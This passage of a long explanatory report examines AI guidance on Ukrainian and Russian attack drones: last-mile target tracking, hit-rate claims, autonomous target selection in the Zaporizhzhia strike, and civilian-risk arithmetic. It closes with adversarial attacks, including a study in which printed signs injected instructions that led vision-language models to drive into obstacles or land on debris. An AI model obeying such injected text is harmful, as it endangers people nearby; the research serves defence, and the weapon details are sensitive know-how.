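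Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPVs typically succeeded only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reached only 30 to 50%. Jamming caused some of the failures, but pilots also had to cope with bad weather, stress and a signal delay of two to three seconds, in which a vehicle at 80 km/h moves 44 to 67 metres. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) reports that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024, wrote that he ended up "a bit disillusioned".

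### Cables and relay drones

The simplest way to avoid jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries commands and video as light. Russia began using these drones in mid-2024, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. They hit armoured vehicles precisely and were simple enough to build in large numbers. The institute believes Russian developers probably chose them because they didn't want to wait for machine vision to mature. In 2025 Ukrainian forces were trying to catch up.

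The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and its spool adds weight that could have been battery or explosive. Armies also have to find enough fibre. In *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law says that a supply crisis is pushing manufacturers and military units towards autonomous drones, which he says are cheaper and fly farther. He sells the competing technology, so he benefits from the shortage he describes.

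A relay drone improves the radio link by hovering between the pilot and the attack drone and passing the signals on. This extends the radio horizon. On flat ground, two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂, in metres, can reach each other over about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. A pilot's antenna 5 metres up can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 50 km away, but only from about 18 km once the drone descends to 5 metres. A relay at 200 metres could reach the low drone from about 67 km. Hills and trees shorten all these distances.

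To use a relay, the unit has to keep a second drone in the air and often needs a second crew. The enemy can shoot the relay down or jam its links. CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable in fast-changing conditions.

Longer flights make the problem worse. The Vyriy 15, a Ukrainian FPV in the $500 class with AI guidance for the final approach, reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 km away (Amir, 2026, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*). By the same formula, a drone at that distance would have to stay about 600 metres up to remain in direct radio reach of a 5-metre antenna, but it has to descend to hit its target.

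### Finding the way by camera

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its position from pictures of the ground. In one method, visual odometry, software follows points such as a road junction from frame to frame and calculates how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up, so a 1% error in distance puts the estimated position 1 km out after 100 km.

Matching the camera's pictures to a stored map removes this accumulated error. Before launch, the crew loads satellite images of the route. In flight, the software uses the odometry estimate to choose which part of the map to search, then looks there for the roads, rivers and contours in the camera's view. Matching works poorly over water or large uniform fields, and snow or fresh destruction can make the ground look different from the stored images.

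Height also limits camera navigation. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its system at first worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras could pick out too few features on the ground from higher up. The company later extended the range to 300 metres.

Ukraine's long-range drones need camera navigation to cross a strip of Russian jammers about 60 km wide along the border. CSIS reports that their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. A pilot may still steer the drone at the end of the flight. As of March 2025, the Lyutyi could fly parts of its route by itself, but an operator steered most of the final approach, in one case to a target over 1,250 km away. This drone reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operator stays in contact with it.

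Ukraine's newer mid-range drones reverse this order. An operator first flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, and the onboard computer then takes over navigation and targeting, according to the Defence Ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. In some of these drones, the computer may also pick the target.

### How TFL-1 steers to a marked target

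Last-mile guidance on a small FPV leaves the choice of target to the pilot. The Fourth Law's TFL-1, the module in the drone that NPR watched near Kyiv, is a camera and a small computer board with software, and it fits where the front camera usually goes. CSIS put its price at $50 to $100. In November 2025 the French newspaper Le Monde gave the same range, which is less than a tenth of the cost of a typical FPV, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*.

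The company showed CSIS how an attack works:

1. The pilot flies towards the target and finds it on a video screen, part of which shows an enlarged view.
2. With the target in the enlarged view, the pilot flips a switch. A red square appears around the target, and the onboard computer takes control.
3. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame, while a neural network refines its outline.
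4. A second algorithm handles the flying and keeps the drone on course as the target moves.
5. The cycle repeats until impact.

The pilot has to lock on to the target before the drone enters the jammed zone. If the pilot locks on at 500 metres and the jammer reaches 300, the drone flies 200 metres with its radio still working, which takes about 7 seconds at 30 metres per second. It then crosses the jammed zone without needing a signal.

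The claimed lock-on distance grew from 400–500 metres in November 2025 to as much as 1 km in July 2026. The later figure is for the Kolibri 10 Advance, another FPV with TFL-1, which its makers said could also track a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, according to 24 Kanal's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*. It carries 1 to 4 kg over 15 to 40 km, depending on the load. 24 Kanal also reported that a night version of The Fourth Law's own Lupynis drone locks on at 50 to 800 metres, flies up to 30 km and costs 48,000 hryvnias.

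Jammers along the front line are harder to deal with, because they can cut the link before the pilot has seen any target. The Kolibri has a cruise mode that holds its height, speed and direction without commands, and the VGI-9, a rival module, has one too. The pilot still needs the video to return on the far side of the jamming to mark a target. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that crews were struggling to bring quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target.

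### When the target turns, hides or blends in

This kind of tracking software generally keeps a picture of the target and an estimate of its movement. When a lorry turns, its long side replaces its narrow front in view, so the software has to keep updating the picture. If it does so while a tree partly hides the lorry, the tree can become part of the picture, and the drone may steer towards the tree.

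When the target disappears completely, the software can steer towards the place where it should reappear. That works if the lorry keeps its speed and direction. At 80 km/h the lorry covers 44 metres in two seconds, so if it stops under the trees, the forecast is soon wrong by more than the lorry's length. Designers have to decide in advance whether the drone then continues to the last estimated position, searches or gives up.

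The software can switch to something else if the target resembles its surroundings. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A neural network that has learned what vehicles look like is less likely to confuse one with rubble, and TFL-1 has a separate mode that uses such a network to attack vehicles. The network could still confuse two similar lorries driving close together.

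The angle of approach also affects how much time the drone has to correct its course. A drone flying at 120 km/h behind a lorry moving at 80 km/h gains on it by only 11 metres per second, so it needs 45 seconds to close a gap of 500 metres. If they approach each other head-on, the drone closes the same gap in 9 seconds.

Distance makes all of these problems harder. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces a picture 1,000 pixels wide. At 500 metres the picture spans 577 metres, so a lorry 2.5 metres wide fills about four pixels and a soldier fills less than one. At 100 metres the lorry fills 22. This helps explain why the Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and why an engineer in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade told Le Monde that recognising people reliably would require better cameras.

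### How often guided drones hit

The published figures on hits come from different people and don't all measure the same thing. Pilots of the 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade had used TFL-1 since March 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). Azhnyuk first claimed a gain of two to three times, apparently in June 2025, in a post covered by dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*. In September he told UNITED24 Media that the gain was two to four times, at 10% higher cost. The soldiers' results come from Le Monde, as relayed by Velhan and by Inshe TV's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025).

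| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CSIS, after interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers | 10–20% of attacks hit without autonomous navigation, 70–80% with it |
| About June 2025 | The Fourth Law | 2–3 times as effective |
| September 2025 | The Fourth Law | 2–4 times as effective |
| November 2025 | A unit's first tests of TFL-1 | 10 hits in 10 launches |
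| November 2025 | A Nemesis pilot, in combat | About half of 20 launches |
| July 2026 | Makers of the Kolibri 10 Advance | 2–4 times as effective |

In early June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War was much less optimistic than CSIS had been in March. It concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. It quoted a manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years, and who called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on frontline drones.

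The size of the gain depends on what the guided drones are compared with. CSIS describes its figures as a three- to fourfold improvement, although going from 10–20% to 70–80% would be a gain of 3.5 to eight times. Compared with the 30–50% that skilled pilots reached by hand, the guided drones would do less than three times as well. 24 Kanal points out that the Kolibri's makers gave no details of the testing behind their claim.

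The soldiers' numbers are more informative because they are counts of launches, but the samples are small. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten hits in ten launches are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 69%, and ten in twenty with a rate anywhere from 27 to 73%. Combat is also harder than a test, so a lower hit rate there is unsurprising. Ten in twenty is still well above the 10 to 15% that operators had described to CSIS.

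An army can decide to buy the module without knowing the exact gain. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time. Each hit then takes about 6.7 drones and costs about $3,300. If a $50 module raises the hit rate to 50%, each hit takes two drones and costs $1,100. The module adds 10% to the price of a drone, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a tenth, here from 15% to above 16.5%. All the claimed gains are far larger than that.

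Use of AI guidance has grown quickly. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. In September 2025 Azhnyuk predicted that most frontline drones would have something like TFL-1 within six to nine months, Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported. By July 2026 Axe was describing the use of such guidance for the final approach as widespread. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says AI guidance on the mid-range Hornet drone works even without a connection.

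### The trials of September 2026

In 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, held the country's first large test of last-mile guidance under a single set of rules. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the task set for seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

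These results suggest that developers have largely overcome the trouble with moving targets at 500 metres that the manufacturer described in 2025. They are weaker evidence about any single product, because a drone that often misses can still pass. A drone that hits with probability p on each attempt passes with probability p²(3 − 2p), so one that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time has a 78% chance.

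The ministry's description doesn't mention jamming, and 2 km is a small part of a typical mission. In April the ministry had tested new FPVs from eight manufacturers at distances up to 25 km under several types of jamming, and only some completed every task, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026). That report doesn't specify whether those drones had AI guidance.

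The ministry announced with the September results that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it gave no starting number. Launching ten times as many guided drones would produce ten times as many hits at the same accuracy, so the figure is better evidence of wider use than of a higher hit rate.

### What the pilot can no longer change

The ministry also said that a human still decides whether to strike. Soldiers will decide on each mission whether to use the guidance, according to RBC-Ukraine. With TFL-1, people decide whether to launch, where to search, which object to mark and when to hand over control. DroneXL (2026) emphasises that nobody has claimed that the Kolibri seeks out targets on its own.

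The pilot can also correct the attack while the radio link lasts. The Kolibri's operator can move the aim point, and the VGI-9's pilot can nudge the drone with the control stick, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank.

Once the link is gone, the pilot can't move the aim point, switch to another vehicle or call off the attack. At 120 km/h, a drone that locked on from 1 km away takes 30 seconds to arrive. A vehicle travelling at 80 km/h covers almost 670 metres in that time and could reach a village street or pull up beside a bus. Its crew could climb out with their hands raised. Without video, the pilot wouldn't see any of this, although the laws of war require an attacker to call off a strike if the target turns out to be civilian.

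A longer lock-on distance protects the drone from larger jammers, but it also lengthens the time when nobody can stop the drone. The pilot has to choose the target from a less detailed picture, too. With the camera in the earlier example, a lorry 1 km away is about two pixels wide, which is too few to tell an army lorry from a civilian one. Optical zoom or a second drone watching from nearby can help.

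If developers programmed the drone to break off its attack whenever it lost contact, the enemy could stop every attack by jamming, which the guidance is supposed to prevent. A fibre-optic drone avoids this conflict because, unless the cable breaks, the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment.

Software can also influence the choice of target before lock-on. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, has quoted praise for AI that finds a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when the pilot may not even see it. A pilot who accepts that square still chooses the target, but relies on the software to recognise what it is.

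## When the drone chooses the target

With last-mile guidance, a pilot marks one vehicle and the software follows it. In autonomous target selection, the crew instead loads a route, a search area and a list of object types, such as "tank" or "artillery piece". The drone then attacks something in the area that its software matches to the list, without anyone marking it first.

### From a marked object to a list of types

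The Molniya, a Russian attack plane made of foam and plywood, exists in both versions. The mass-produced model at first cost about $300. According to CSIS, its operator locks on to a target, and if the radio link fails, the software keeps following a moving patch that contrasts with its background. Because the operator has already chosen the target, the software works without classifying the patch, and it would follow a tractor in the same way as a tank.

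A drone that selects its own target also needs an object detector. Russian drones usually carry YOLOv5, a neural network that anyone can download, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). For each camera frame, such a network draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. An attack could then work like this:

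1. The drone flies to the search area by comparing the ground below with stored images.
2. The detector examines each frame, and the software discards every box whose label is not on the list.
3. If a remaining box scores above a set threshold, say 0.8, the software treats that object as the target. When several qualify, a rule picks one, such as the nearest.
4. Guidance software steers the drone into the object, as it would after a pilot's lock-on.

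Steps 2 and 3 replace the pilot's choice. A developer can add them to a drone that already has a good enough camera and computer, so the two kinds of drone may look identical from outside, as Hindustan Times points out.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 3 July 2026 Beskrestnov warned that Russian forces had begun using an AI version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. "A UAV detector no longer saves you," he wrote, as quoted in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026). These detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, and the new version sent none.

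Three days later, about six drones flew into the city together. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The Insider reports that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station.

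The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian officials showed its reporters the partly intact wreckage of two drones. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Specialists could read one unencrypted module, which contained terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone would attack.

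Much of the account is inference, and the conclusions come from different people.

| Conclusion | Basis | Who draws it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody piloted the drone | No antennas in the wreckage, no radio signals from the group | Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and investigators |
| Its software could choose a target | The code on the module | Ukrainian experts who examined the code |
| It was probably aiming for propane tanks | The object types in the code, and the course towards the station | Ukrainian officials and experts, as reported by the Times |
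| These were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting | Comparison with earlier cases | Kateryna Bondar of CSIS |

The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio, but weaker evidence that the software chose the target. A drone that follows stored images to a fixed point doesn't need an antenna either, and it could hit a neighbouring wall if its position were slightly wrong. The case for autonomous selection therefore depends mainly on the code. Code shows what a drone was able to do, but investigators would need a record of the flight to know what it did in the last seconds.

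It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza says the readable module came from the drone that struck the city, while The Insider says the modules were recovered from the wreckage of other drones. The Times article does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukraine, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. However, Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. Beskrestnov had also described the weapon before the strike, so Ukrainian officials didn't invent it afterwards to explain the deaths. This drone most likely chose its own target, but nobody has published proof that it did.

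### Earlier claims

Bondar's claim is narrower than some headlines because it covers only civilians and only Russian drones. In June 2026, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* relayed a New Scientist report of an earlier case. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that about two years before, in a battlefield test, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. If the account is right, soldiers died this way well before the civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

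The best-known dispute concerns Libya. In 2020, Turkish-backed forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that uncrewed aircraft and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" then hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters. It named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, as one such weapon and said these systems had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

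Although the word "find" suggests that the drones searched for targets themselves, the panel says only that they could attack without a data connection to the operator. A drone with last-mile guidance can also do that after lock-on. The panel doesn't attribute any particular death to Kargu-2. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

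An article from The Verge, reproduced by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes two experts who disagreed about what to conclude. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to identify targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London said the drone could be used autonomously but outsiders did not know whether it had been. He added that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to tell which weapon killed whom. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised software that could respond to vehicles and people. After the panel's report, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

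More physical evidence exists about Russia's V2U, a drone that carries up to 3 kg of explosive over 40 to 60 km. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself, as Mezha's *GUR revealed details of a new Russian AI drone* reports. Operators could also fly it by hand through a Ukrainian mobile phone network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

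That second ability matters for dating the change. CSIS reports that the V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, while those from October and November had no external communication system. Yet CSIS's main example of autonomous behaviour is from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. If those drones also had modems, a person might have redirected them. CSIS also infers that V2Us recognise one another by marks painted on their wings, but says it can't confirm this.

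The later drones are stronger evidence, since nobody could have steered them by radio. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. CSIS says Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. This seems to conflict with the claim that the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first, although "casualties" can mean people who were only wounded.

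Other specialists were more cautious. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews and concluded that drones able to navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot did not yet exist. One programmer it interviewed said only that such systems are extremely hard to make reliable at scale, which does not rule out Russia using unreliable ones. Ukraine has tested drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths have been reported from the tests.

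In future cases, even better-preserved wreckage may not show whether a drone was operating autonomously. Kallenborn said the Kargu-2 looks the same whether it flies autonomously or under manual control, because the difference is in the programming. An army could fit an antenna to an autonomous drone, which might lead investigators to conclude that someone had piloted it, and could hide the code with encryption. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), opening the AI Molniya's top cover sets off a charge meant to destroy the drone before anyone can examine it.

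### Why armies want it

Jammers along the front can cut the video feed before a pilot has found a target to mark. A drone that selects its own target can cross the jammed zone and search on the other side. It can also find a lorry that has moved a few hundred metres since a reconnaissance drone photographed it.

Without radio signals, the drone is harder to detect and doesn't reveal where its crew is. Crews need that protection, because Russia's Rubicon drone unit has made Ukrainian operators a priority target. Jamming, a cheap defence, has no effect on the drone, so the defender has to shoot it down. Ukrainian crews used interceptor drones for the first confirmed kill of an AI Molniya, announced a few days after the Zaporizhzhia strike.

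An army short of soldiers also benefits because each operator can launch more drones. Suppose a flight takes 20 minutes. A pilot who steers every drone can fly three an hour, while someone who only loads the route and launches a drone every two minutes can send 30. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that letting one operator control several strikes at once would be a significant advantage for Ukraine. The army would also depend less on highly skilled pilots, who are scarce. The hardware is cheap enough for this. Even at the retail price of $249, adding a Jetson Orin computer would bring the cost of a $300 Molniya drone to about $550.

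Supporters of autonomous drones also make a humanitarian argument, which Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, summarised in a 2013 report that Rešlová reproduces. They compare the machine with the people who would otherwise make the choice, whose conduct in war is often poor. If software could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, an army might even have a duty to use it. The alternative to an autonomous drone may also be an artillery barrage, whose shells can't change course to avoid a bus.

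The argument depends on the software recognising objects well, and the evidence that it does is weak. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield trials, drones with AI often overlooked targets that a good pilot would have noticed. Snow can confuse a detector trained on summer footage. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said his model identifies Russian targets with more than 80% certainty, and showed its confidence scores on pictures of Russian combat vehicles. Those scores don't measure how often the model would mistake a civilian van for a target.

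### Why a good detector can pick mostly civilian vehicles

Suppose a drone searches an area that contains 2 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones. Its detector recognises 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. On average it flags 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 military vehicles and 200 × 0.01 = 2.0 civilian ones. Slightly more than half of the vehicles it flags are civilian, although both rates make the detector seem very accurate.

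The share of wrong selections depends on how common the target is as well as on the detector, which is known as the base-rate problem. If there are M military and C civilian vehicles, and the detector flags a fraction s of the military vehicles and f of the civilian ones, the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian is fC/(sM + fC). The figures here are all invented.

| Situation | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Right selections | Wrong selections | Wrong share |
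|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 | 200 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Busy road | 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |
| Better detector, f = 0.2% | 2 | 200 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 17% |
| Area with little traffic | 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Armoured column | 40 | 5 | 38 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

Cutting the detector's chance of flagging a civilian vehicle to a fifth helps less here than moving the search to an empty area. The same drone can therefore pose a fairly low risk to civilians when it attacks a military column in open country and a very high one in a town.

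A single attack drone selects only one target. If it meets the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it flags, it will hit a civilian vehicle about 45% of the time. This figure is below 51% because the detector flags no civilian vehicle on about one flight in seven.

A developer can raise the confidence threshold. If the detector then flags only 0.1% of civilian vehicles but recognises just 60% of military ones, it averages 1.2 correct selections and 0.2 wrong ones, so 14% of its selections are wrong. But it also misses 40% of the military vehicles, which an army that is losing ground may not accept.

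The arithmetic also treats errors as independent, but in a village where farmers drive 20 old army lorries, the detector could make 20 similar errors. Requiring it to flag a vehicle in several consecutive frames would remove some random mistakes, but it would not help with a lorry that looks military in every frame.

### Surrender, wounds and bystanders

An attack can be unlawful even when the drone labels its target correctly. The laws of war protect soldiers who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. They also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

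A detector that has learned to recognise soldiers may give a soldier the same label after he raises his hands to surrender. Developers could train it to recognise raised hands, but people also surrender by waving a cloth or lying face down. The camera may also show too little detail. With the 1,000-pixel camera from the earlier example, an arm 10 cm thick fills less than one pixel at 100 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in just over three seconds.

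Wounded soldiers wear the same uniform as soldiers who can still fight. On a thermal camera, a man lying still in a field could be unconscious or aiming a rifle. Haftar's fighters in Libya were not protected from attack just because they were retreating, but some may have been wounded or trying to surrender. A drone programmed to look for fighters would have had to distinguish those men from the others.

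Even if a drone correctly identifies a tank, attacking it can be unlawful because of the danger to bystanders, such as people queuing for a bus nearby. Software might count the people its sensors detect, but it would miss those indoors. It would also have to weigh the harm to bystanders against the military value of destroying the tank, which depends on whether the tank is about to attack or has been standing there for a week with a broken track.

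In Zaporizhzhia, the software may have been searching for exactly the objects its developers intended. Propane tanks at a petrol station are normally civilian property, unless an army's use of the station makes it a military target. A camera can't show who buys the fuel, so the people who chose the object type and the station had to judge whether it was a military target. A better detector would not have corrected a mistake in that judgement.

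Human pilots also get these things wrong, sometimes deliberately. But a pilot with working video can notice a white flag and turn away. When a drone selects its own target, people have to account for such possibilities before launch, mainly by restricting where and when it can search.

### Limits set before launch

In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the ICRC recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an attack. It wanted to restrict targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. Developers can build several of these limits into a drone.

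| Limit | How it works | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The software ignores objects outside a boundary on its map | Harm to civilians inside the boundary, or strikes outside it if the drone misjudges its position |
| Time | The search ends after a set number of minutes | Harm to people who arrive during those minutes |
| Object type | The software attacks only objects with certain labels | Wrong labels, and harm to bystanders or a crew that is surrendering |
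| Self-deactivation | The drone disarms its warhead if it finds no target | Any strike before that, or a failure of the mechanism |

An area limit is only as accurate as the drone's navigation. If a drone without satellite navigation can be 200 metres off, its programmers have to draw the boundary 200 metres inside the area they want to search. A search area 2 km square then shrinks to a square 1.6 km across, or 64% of the original area. A tight boundary around the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia might not have saved anyone, because the drone missed and hit a building nearby, but keeping such drones out of cities would have. The ICRC's recommendations include this restriction, as a limit to places where no civilians are present.

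A time limit restricts how old the commander's information can get, but a bus travelling at 50 km/h can cross the 2 km square in under two and a half minutes. A search too short for that to happen would often end before the drone found anything.

Limits on object type work best when the sensor responds to something that civilians don't have. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dives at air-defence radars by following their signals. Kallenborn pointed out that a child walking down the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar, but an AI system might mistake the child for a soldier. A Harpy can still kill people near the radar.

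Self-deactivation protects people after the search ends. If the mechanism fails in 2% of drones, 1,000 drones that find no target will leave about 20 live warheads on the ground. The AI Molniya's anti-inspection charge adds to that danger, because an unexploded drone can go off when a farmer or investigator opens it.

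## Deliberate deception of cameras, sensors and navigation

A detector may mistake a farmer's old army lorry for a military target by accident, but an opponent can also cause errors on purpose, which makes a low error rate less reassuring. Suppose a network misreads one in every 10,000 pictures of road signs. A car will rarely come across such a picture by chance, but someone who finds one can print it and put it up beside a road, where every passing car with that network may misread it. Researchers call an input designed to cause an error an "adversarial example".

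An onboard model has little information with which to detect deception, because the pixel values and distances it receives may be the same for a real object and a good imitation. A robotaxi can check an unexpected stop sign against its map or ask a remote agent, but a drone with no radio has only its own sensors and whatever data its crew loaded before launch.

### Altered road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). The stickers looked like graffiti to a person, but an image classifier labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. But the team had built the classifier and had full access to it. The classifier worked on pictures already cropped to the sign, and its output didn't control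 the car.

Production cars were harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used three published methods, including Eykholt's, to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent cars. They drove the cars at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Because manufacturers keep their software secret, the team designed the stickers using publicly available models and hoped they would also work on the cars. Of 30 combinations of method, model, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, one of which used Eykholt's method, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

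Three runs are too few to show that the other combinations never work. A sticker that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time. The test also covered only the function that displays signs to the driver, not the steering or brakes.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory for signs partly explains the failures. Three of the four cars could store a sign after one second in view, and still had it in memory a minute after the team hid it. This memory makes it easier to plant a false sign than to hide a real one. Suppose a car has 20 chances to read a sign as it approaches, and stores the sign if it reads it once. A sticker that works 90% of the time on each chance hides the sign on all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), but a false sign that works 10% of the time on each chance is stored 88% of the time. The real difference would be smaller, because successive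 frames resemble one another.

In a later test, reported in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove production cars past altered signs ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing warning in 97% of runs overall. This test, too, measured only what the cars displayed. A driver can ignore an absurd speed limit, but a driverless car needs a map or a rule to reject it.

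### Misleading text

Some newer driving models process both images and language, so they can read a notice that wasn't in their training data, but they may also treat its words as an instruction.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small robot car. A model received the car's camera images and replied with a driving command. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop, but the team put up a printed sign telling the car to go on. They also added signs to images for three other tasks. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL, an openly available model.

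| Task | GPT-4o errors without a sign | GPT-4o errors with a sign | InternVL errors without a sign | InternVL errors with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |
| Driving decisions from pictures | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a particular car from the air | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |

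In simulated flights with two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris, the drone always landed on the clear one. After the team put a sign on the roof with debris, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition, so a newer model that reads even better won't necessarily be safer.

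None of these tests used a full-size vehicle or a model trained for a commercial robotaxi. The attackers also knew the model's instructions and could test signs on it beforehand. That preparation mattered because one sign failed in one colour scheme and worked in another. A separate check on the planned path, like the one on Waymo's cars, could still stop a car from hitting an obstacle even if a sign misled the model. It would help less against a sign that directed the car into an empty but closed street.

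The simplest defence is to make the model ignore text, but then it would also ignore a road worker's handwritten sign. Burbano and colleagues also consider accepting instructions only from people the system can identify, which works for a household smart speaker but not on a public street. They conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation, which is much harder than filtering out words.

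### False laser returns and satellite signals

Someone who aims a strong enough laser at a lidar can replace the real echoes with false ones. The software may then detect a wall that doesn't exist or miss a person in front of the sensor.

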